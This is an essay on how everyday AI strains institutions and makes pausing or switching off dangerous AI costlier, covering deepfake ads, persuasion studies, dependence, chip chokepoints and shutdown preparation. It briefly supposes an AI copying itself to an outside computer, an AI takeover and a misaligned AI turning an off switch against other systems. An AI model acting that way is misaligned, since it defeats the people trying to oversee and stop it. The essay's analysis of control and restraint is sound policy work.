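Governments are unlikely to act on a danger unless enough people agree that it is real. Besides deceiving people, fabricated content can give them an excuse to reject real evidence. If a laboratory published logs of an AI copying itself to an outside computer, anyone who disliked the implications could say the logs were fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage liars gain from this doubt the *liar's dividend*.

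Fabrication has become common in American politics. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to a Poynter count that Nieman Lab reported that month. That was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, a multiple that is so large mainly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000. The tracking firm AdImpact had projected about $10.8 billion in political advertising for the whole 2026 cycle, so AI-generated ads probably accounted for less than 2% of that spending.

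Fortune reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others showed real people saying things they never said, such as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. These figures show how much unlabelled content people saw, but not whether it deceived them or changed their votes.

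Experiments give a better idea of how AI can change opinions. In a study in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. But the study recruited people to hold these conversations, whereas a real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

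The same ability can also bring people closer to the truth. In another study in *Science*, from 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and rated more than 99% of them true. So AI can help or hinder agreement, depending largely on who instructs it and which chatbots people trust.

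Experts also have to rely on what others write. The Next Web describes a study that found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold, though the researchers still found no fabricated references in more than 99% of papers. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly had not checked what AI wrote for them. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

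### Less time for rare dangers

Weaker AI does a lot of ordinary harm. Criminals use it for fraud, chatbots give people dangerous advice, and workers fear for their jobs, although studies have so far found only limited effects on employment. People harmed in these ways can sue, testify and vote, whereas an AI takeover has not yet harmed anyone. A legislature with time for only one AI bill this year may therefore choose a bill about fraud over one about preventing a takeover.

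Worrying about one danger does not seem to make voters worry less about others. In experiments with 10,800 people that Hoes and Gilardi published in 2025, reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more concerned about that threat, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test whether concern about immediate harms reduces concern about the threat to human existence. They also measured concern, which takes much less time and effort than holding committee hearings.

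Government budgets show the competition more clearly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created the Department of Homeland Security and moved its disaster agency, FEMA, into it. In July 2005 Congress's auditors reported that nearly three quarters of the department's grant money for local emergency services went to programmes focused on terrorism. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans the next month. The poor response had many causes, but the government had clearly been preparing most for its previous catastrophe. Hurricanes are far more common than attacks on that scale, but recent and vivid dangers tend to get priority over common ones.

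Responding to ordinary harms takes time that officials could spend on dangerous AI, but it can also give them legal powers, experience and public support that are useful against larger harms. They could not easily get these by warning of something that has never happened. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could subpoena AI companies this year because it already had consumer protection powers. An agency that needed a law about catastrophes could not yet have acted.

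### Fewer experts and more reliance on tools

Companies that build AI can pay far more than governments. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 41% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2011, and a similar share stayed in universities. By 2022, about 71% went to industry and 20% to universities, and very few joined governments. An agency without enough specialists has to accept a company's account of whether its model is safe, or ask an AI tool for an opinion that the agency cannot check.

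Relying on tools can then make the shortage worse. Junior officials usually learn to judge difficult cases by working on easier ones. If AI handles the easy cases, the agency saves money for some years but has nobody ready to replace its senior staff when they leave.

Handing judgement to a tool can also create years of extra work. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused roughly 30,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it used an algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and officials then spent years reviewing cases and compensating families.

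Specialists do sometimes move from AI companies to government. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the UK's AI Security Institute, and other senior staff there came from leading laboratories. A few dozen good experts can make a large difference in testing the most advanced models if developers give them access, so a government may not need thousands.

### Do AI systems destroy institutions?

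Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). By institutions they mean the shared rules and habits of a field such as law, education or journalism, which organisations like courts and newspapers put into practice. They think institutions are valuable mainly because they can adapt while people continue to accept their authority. A response to dangerous AI would also need this ability.

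Their argument covers three kinds of damage:

- *Expertise.* If AI does a task well, people stop practising it and no longer pass on what they know. If it does the task badly, somebody has to find and repair the mistakes.
- *Decisions.* AI removes the stages at which a person might stop, disagree or explain. When an automated filter rejects a medical claim, for example, the patient may learn only that the bill has gone up.
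- *Relationships.* People who deal with AI instead of colleagues get less practice in arguing in good faith, and feel less commitment to a common purpose.

Hartzog and Silbey say AI systems would damage institutions even if the systems respected privacy and treated everyone equally, because the damage comes from using them as their designers intended.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, replies that these critics compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, according to his summary reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. In real courts, many people have no lawyer, and their alternative to imperfect advice from AI is often no advice at all. Perlman discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped him draft the reply.

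Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship. He sees Perlman as weighing harms against benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as treating the danger as so severe and irreversible that people should take precautions without waiting for proof. He also compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire, because trust in institutions was falling, and their own members were losing respect for their rules, long before chatbots.

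The three mechanisms are plausible, and the Dutch scandal and the radiologists who followed bad AI suggestions illustrate the first two. But the argument about expertise counts both good and bad AI work as damage, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Hartzog and Silbey also rely on the premise that AI "can only look backwards", yet AI systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. Their paper gives institutions good reasons to be careful about where they use AI, but it does not show that they will collapse.

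### Damage that accumulates

Strain could matter even if it alone doesn't cause any institution to collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

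Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot restore order or coordinate because people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without these earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

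A simple model shows how frequency alone can do this. Suppose response capacity starts at 100, each shock removes 10 points, and each year people repair half of what is missing. With one shock a year, capacity never falls below 80. With four a year, it eventually falls to about 37 after each shock.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness explains why a crisis would spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic. She also responds to the objection that the process is too complicated to predict. She says people should monitor it for critical thresholds, but does not specify which warning signs to look for.

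Her two types of catastrophe could also combine. A dangerous AI might finally cause the catastrophe with an attack that a less damaged world could have stopped. Weaker AI would then have contributed without coming close to causing a permanent collapse itself.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario, and a similar one by Kulveit and colleagues in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. In both, each problem makes the others worse, and society moves towards disaster with little opposition. But people have often resisted technologies that threatened them. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Hollywood writers,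 for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

People can react to dangerous AI before it arrives. The paper uses *social singularity* for a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI. If enough voters, officials and investors believe such AI is close, they may restrict AI development before anyone builds it, and so make their own prediction false. Countries may react differently because their laws and traditions of protecting workers differ.

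In the model above, stronger reactions would mean faster repair. If alarm led people to repair three-quarters of the damage in a year instead of half, then with four shocks a year, capacity just after each shock would settle at about 66 instead of 37.

But resistance is not always useful. The Luddites did not stop the machines, and Parliament made breaking them a capital crime. The paper warns that a revolt may strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it, and that groups who depend on AI may come into conflict with those it has harmed. Such a conflict might make it harder for a country to agree on safety rules. The critique is therefore a good reason to doubt any scenario in which people passively accept their decline. It gives less reason to expect that their resistance would be well aimed, and it does not estimate how likely each outcome is.

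### How institutions grow stronger

Wall Street had a problem much like arXiv's in the 1960s. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange roughly doubled between 1965 and 1968, while brokers still moved paper certificates by hand. They fell so far behind that the exchange closed every Wednesday from June to December 1968 to let them catch up. More than a hundred firms failed or merged. In 1973 the industry opened a central depository that recorded changes of ownership without moving the certificates, and markets now handle billions of shares a day. The Wednesday closures, like arXiv's cap, gave people time to replace a method that had become too slow for the volume.

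Shocks can also lead governments to adopt new powers quickly. In autumn 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. No federal law had required its maker to test it for safety. A stronger drug law had been stalled in Congress since 1933, and Congress passed it by June 1938. Governments sometimes act without a disaster. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

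Institutions can also use AI to deal with AI. AAAI, one of the main AI conferences, added AI-written reviews to its human ones for its 2026 meeting. An agency could use AI to group a million public comments by argument, check every citation in a court filing, or compare a company's safety report with its earlier ones. If AI does the initial sorting well, ten people may be able to do the work of a hundred.

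Even the heaviest users of AI may find that delays move to another stage of their work. Codreanu and colleagues, at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck. Software maintainers have had the same problem, with AI finding flaws faster than they can fix them.

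The scientists reported their own time savings, and two of the three organisations behind the survey develop or sell AI. A longer list of hypotheses can also be useful, because researchers can choose the best ones to test. But an institution under pressure should spend the saved hours on whatever step has become the slowest.

The main weakness of the historical argument is that institutions adapted slowly. Wall Street took five years to get from its Wednesday closures to its depository. The printing press reached Europe around 1450, spread the religious disputes of the Reformation, and may have contributed to wars that lasted until 1648. It also made scientific journals possible, but the first ones appeared only in 1665. People remember these as successes partly because they live in the societies that survived. If dangerous AI arrives while institutions are still strained, any strength they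 would have gained later will not help.

### How to tell whether capacity has fallen

The figures on papers, ads and jobs don't measure how well people can deal with dangerous AI. arXiv could close for a year without affecting whether a government can stop a training run, and a government could answer every letter on time and still have nobody who can tell whether a model is dangerous.

By the most direct comparison, capacity has grown. In 2022 no government had a specialised body that tested the most advanced models. By 2026 the British institute had found dangerous abilities, investigated an incident of its own and warned the prime minister, though it still depended on companies for access. But AI has improved a great deal in the same period. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the relationship as a simple difference:

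gap = AI's capabilities − people's capacity to control AI.

They warn that there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. Control may still be adequate when the gap grows, if safeguards have a comfortable margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

More useful evidence would come from tests of particular abilities, which governments could repeat every year.

| Ability | Yearly test | Sign that it has declined |
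|---|---|---|
| Noticing a danger | A developer hides a harmless imitation of a dangerous ability in a model, and government testers look for it | They find it less often, or need more time |
| Agreeing on it | Researchers ask legislators from each party about the basic facts of a well-documented incident | Fewer accept the facts after seeing the evidence |
| Acting in time | Officials rehearse an emergency with realistic documents, some of them fabricated | They take longer to reach a lawful decision, or more often make the wrong one |

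Officials should run each test at two difficulties: a fixed one, to find out whether they are improving, and one that reflects the latest AI, to find out whether they are fast enough. Suppose they need 30 days to handle the fixed version in 2027 and 20 days in 2029. They have improved. But if the updated version allows them 60 days in 2027 and only 15 in 2029, and they still need 20, they have become too slow.

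Even if an agency does worse over time in rehearsals of the same difficulty, that would not show that weaker AI was the cause, because the agency may have lost funding. Organisers could test this by running a rehearsal with a normal inbox and again with thousands of plausible AI-written messages added. If officials do badly only with the added messages, volume is the problem. If they do badly both times, a better filter will not help, and they probably need more experts or clearer legal powers.

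## How dependence on AI changes the cost of stopping

Officials may recognise a danger and have the legal power to act, yet still decide that stopping would be too disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have both the authority and the physical access to switch a system off, but hesitate because it has no workable alternative. That hesitation may become more reasonable the longer people have used weaker AI.

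### One danger, two prices

Suppose, using invented figures, that developing AI for another six months has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that officials value at $100 trillion, a little under a year's world output. Suppose also that a six-month pause would prevent it. The expected harm from continuing is then $1 trillion.

| | Little dependence on AI | Heavy dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|
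| Cost of the pause | $0.2 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Expected harm it prevents | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Net result | gain of $0.8 trillion | loss of $3 trillion |
| Chance of catastrophe at which the pause breaks even | 0.2% | 4% |

Officials in the dependent society may therefore demand much stronger evidence before pausing. Suppose officials in both societies start by estimating a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and each warning event is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if not. One warning raises the estimate to 0.3%, which is enough to justify a pause in the less dependent society. The dependent society needs four warnings, which raise the estimate to 7.5%. If warnings come four months apart, the dependent society pauses a year later.

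An unrecoverable catastrophe would also take away everything people might have achieved in later centuries. Anyone who counts that loss would accept even the expensive pause if the risk of catastrophe were 1%. But voters feel the cost of a pause immediately, and if it works they never see the catastrophe it prevented.

### What people would lose today

So far, the economy as a whole could probably do without AI fairly easily, since AI has added little to output. An early test came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, though less experienced programmers did better. An earlier version of the study found that output halved for two working days and then recovered,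 while more people used tools to get around internet blocks. The loss may therefore look small partly because some programmers got around the ban. ChatGPT was also only a few months old, and programmers now give AI much larger tasks.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at around the same time, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that one ChatGPT fault lasted about half an hour and that some Grok services were disrupted for three and a half hours. Claude had problems for nearly three hours. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) adds Google's Gemini to the list and says that, surprisingly, the world did not stop.

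An outage of a few hours is a weak test of dependence, because most people can do something else until the service returns. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days. Some postponed or abandoned tasks, accepted lower standards or worked overtime. One said she would not have joined if she'd had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. But participants also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it, and some found that colleagues gave better help than the AI.

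Six of the ten participants were students, and the researchers had chosen people who relied heavily on AI. The participants also knew they would get AI back. In a six-month pause, they could not just put off their work, though they would have more time to relearn how to do it.

### Skills and manual fallbacks

Stopping becomes harder each year as people lose skills they no longer practise. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that leaves a skill to AI for ten years needs centuries of practice to recover it. In one scenario, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more of the skill than having no such rule.

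Recovering a lost skill seems unlikely to take centuries, because people can learn from books and from anyone who has kept practising. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary. It resumed in 2015 because of concern about cyberattacks, with help from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. A society may therefore need only a modest number of people to keep practising a skill, provided they can teach others before an emergency.

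The problem is harder for services that run too fast or on too large a scale for people to take over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a cycle in which AI sets the pace of business and firms need more AI to keep up, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that shutting down an AI built into power grids and the financial system could cause disruption on the scale of a civilisation. These are predictions, and the September outages suggest that few essential services yet depend so heavily on the public chatbots. But the outages are little evidence about the AI that banks and armed forces run on their own computers.

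### Money and influence

Investors have much more to lose than the economy as a whole. In November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. About 93% of it, or nearly $1.2 billion a day, came from data centres. Furman expects the buildout to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

People deciding whether to pause should consider the value lost when equipment sits idle, but not money already spent, which is gone either way. If a chip is useful for five years, switching it off for six months wastes a tenth of its life. For equipment worth a year of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest rate, the waste would be about $43 billion. Firms would also still have to repay their debts. The waste would be much smaller if they could keep using the chips to run existing models.

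In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He expects AI companies to grow more powerful and to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI. The companies may also use their own models to persuade the public. He thinks this influence is reversible, but that society's dependence on AI would be hard to reverse.

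### Seven months to replace one supplier

The American government has already had to withdraw an AI system it used for important work. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) describes the order as part of a dispute over AI safety. By April, generals were calling small AI companies that might provide substitutes, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

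Twenty-eight weeks after the order, the Pentagon was still moving classified work from Anthropic's AI to other systems. It expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later in September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

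A large organisation can therefore give up a supplier it depends on, even for sensitive work. But the switch took about seven months, even with a presidential order and rivals eager to help. At the recent pace, AI capabilities would double almost twice in that time. Some of the delay may have come from the legal dispute rather than the technical work. If a government had to withdraw every company's advanced AI at once, there would be no rival to switch to.

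### Fear of falling behind

A country that depends on AI for its economy and defence may be more afraid to pause while a rival continues. People often compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose your country scores a surviving world at 100 if it leads, 60 if the rival leads, and 80 if they share influence, and scores extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

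| Your country's expected score | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 72 | 24 |
| You rush | 50 | 37 |

Your country does best by copying its rival, so an agreement to hold back could last. If dependence on AI makes holding back harmful, the payoffs in the top row fall. If they fall by 10 points, holding back together is still worth 62, and neither side gains by breaking the agreement. If they fall by 25, it is worth only 47, so each side would rather rush, even though both would do better by holding back together than by rushing together. Dependence has then turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries need inspections and penalties to keep an agreement that they previously had reason to keep without them.

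### Carlsmith on restraint

The example comes from Carlsmith's essay on capability restraint. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He distinguishes restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together.

A developer acting alone can "burn a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety. It can also drop out of the race and share its safety research. Neither needs anyone's permission, but a three-month lead gives it only three months for safety work, and the other developers keep going. Collective restraint can come from national regulation, a treaty, or pressure by one country on another. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about national regulation and more pessimistic about international restraint. National governments already require evidence of safety before an airliner can carry passengers, but no neutral world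 regulator exists.

The main benefit of a pause is time for safety research, including research by AI. Carlsmith also wants people to "build the brakes", so that they can stop later if the evidence calls for it. He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. This is roughly the yearly risk from other causes that safe superintelligence might remove, and the threshold depends on whether one counts individual deaths or only threats to humanity's survival. He thinks a pause could easily reduce the risk by this much per year for a few years, though maybe not for decades. The estimate assumes an ideal pause without side effects, so a pause would have to reduce the risk by more if people depended heavily on AI.

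He also describes several dangers:

- Enforcing restraint worldwide could concentrate power over AI in one project or country.
- Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.
- A badly designed pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.
- Progress could build up during the pause and then reach a society that had not adapted to it.

A pause also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Allowing safe projects to continue is difficult too, because international inspectors might have to see a country's most valuable secrets and could pass them to its rivals.

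Carlsmith nevertheless considers restraint worth serious effort. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* does too, and criticizes people worried about AI for often dismissing the idea without examining it. Neither essay shows that a long international pause is likely. But Carlsmith thinks even a few years could be valuable, and a shorter pause is less disruptive to a society that depends on AI.

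### Why a large industry can be easier to control

Growth also gives governments more ways to intervene. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is easier to find than a handful of researchers with ordinary computers. Advanced chips come from a few factories, which rely on specialised machines from even fewer suppliers. Peter Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

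The American chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how governments can use such *chokepoints*. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not import by renting them in other countries. The rule now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in the government's own unit, is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the rule just by splitting the work between buildings.

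Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The government acted even though customers depended on these services. According to The Business Times, unnamed sources said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

The rule is only partial evidence that governments could restrain AI for safety. BIS (2026), the export-control agency that issued it, says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions on sensitive technology. The rule restricts a rival, which is politically much easier than restricting one's own companies. It also formally repeals most of a broader rule from January 2025, including the export classification for AI model weights (the trained parameters). The next administration had declined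 to enforce that broader rule, which shows that a new government can remove its predecessor's restrictions on AI.

Chokepoints are also less useful once a dangerous model exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Peter Barnett notes that a few chips can run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

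Customers, insurers and courts can also restrain companies. The Pentagon, a large customer, dropped a supplier, and a court upheld its decision. The Financial Times reported that some insurers asked American regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies. A hospital that cannot get insurance for an AI system may decide not to use it, even if the law allows it. But customers, insurers and courts respond best to harms that people can see and price, so they would probably do less about an AI takeover, which has never happened.

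Wide use also gives more people a reason to want reliable AI. A company that lost a morning's work in September has reason to pay for a second supplier or set up a manual procedure, which would also make a deliberate shutdown less disruptive. But a second supplier may not help if both fail together. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said that the outage at its Memphis computing centre had affected other firms that use its computers. Nobody has confirmed, however, that the September failures had a common cause. Customers who want reliable AI will support better testing and backups, but may strongly oppose a pause.

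### Restricting one model instead of all AI

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. US airlines could not carry passengers on it for about 20 months, but they kept flying other aircraft. Regulators would almost certainly not have grounded every airliner for that long.

Continuous progress makes a similar approach possible for AI, because every model has a slightly weaker predecessor. Suppose the previous model makes an office 10% more productive than it would be without AI, and the newest makes it 12% more productive. The office would lose more than a tenth of its output if it stopped using AI altogether, but less than 2% if it went back to the previous model. This works only if the developer has kept the old model available and that model does not have the same fault as the new one.

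For the same reason, stopping the training of stronger models is much less disruptive than switching off existing ones. Peter Barnett describes a regime in which governments would ban training above a certain amount of computing power but let people keep using existing models. Hospitals, banks and offices would lose future improvements but keep the services they depend on. Developers and their investors would bear most of the immediate cost.

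A society that depends on AI can still stop before models become dangerous, even if it cannot easily stop afterwards. If people discover that a widely used model could help cause a catastrophe, governments have to control how people run it, and dependence makes every restriction more disruptive.

### What people have to prepare early

| Measure | Cost in a dependent society | What has to exist beforehand |
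|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous model | Low | A working older version and a tested way to switch back |
| Ban one dangerous use | Usually low or moderate | Legal authority and a way to detect the use |
| Stop training stronger models | Moderate, mostly for developers and investors | A register of chips and a trusted way to tell training from ordinary use |
| Remove AI from an essential service | High | Trained staff, spare capacity and a manual procedure |
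| Switch off all advanced AI | Very high | All of the above, in most essential services |

The first two measures should remain feasible for a long time. The others need years of work, which people have to begin before the danger is obvious. Peter Barnett recommends tracking existing chips and requiring new ones to report their location. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a rule for new chips alone would cover half of it after one year and three-quarters after two. But the old chips would still exist, and a determined group might need only some of them.

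Inspectors also need to tell whether a data centre is training a model or running one. Otherwise, rival governments might trust each other only if both switched their chips off, and losing the benefits of existing AI would make a pause a far greater sacrifice. Barnett says the available methods are still prototypes and would have to withstand tampering by governments.

Some of the preparation for a shutdown is administrative. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions that governments would have to answer to build an "off switch" for dangerous AI, such as who may use it, when they should use it, and how to stop hackers or a misaligned AI from using it against other systems. These questions are easier to settle before companies and ministries know exactly how much they would lose in a shutdown.

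Essential services can prepare to stop using AI by rehearsing. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a day each month, record which tasks failed, and keep enough trained staff to cover them. The rehearsals would cost money every year, but they would let officials measure the cost of stopping. Without them, officials might have to rely on an estimate from the company that sells the AI.
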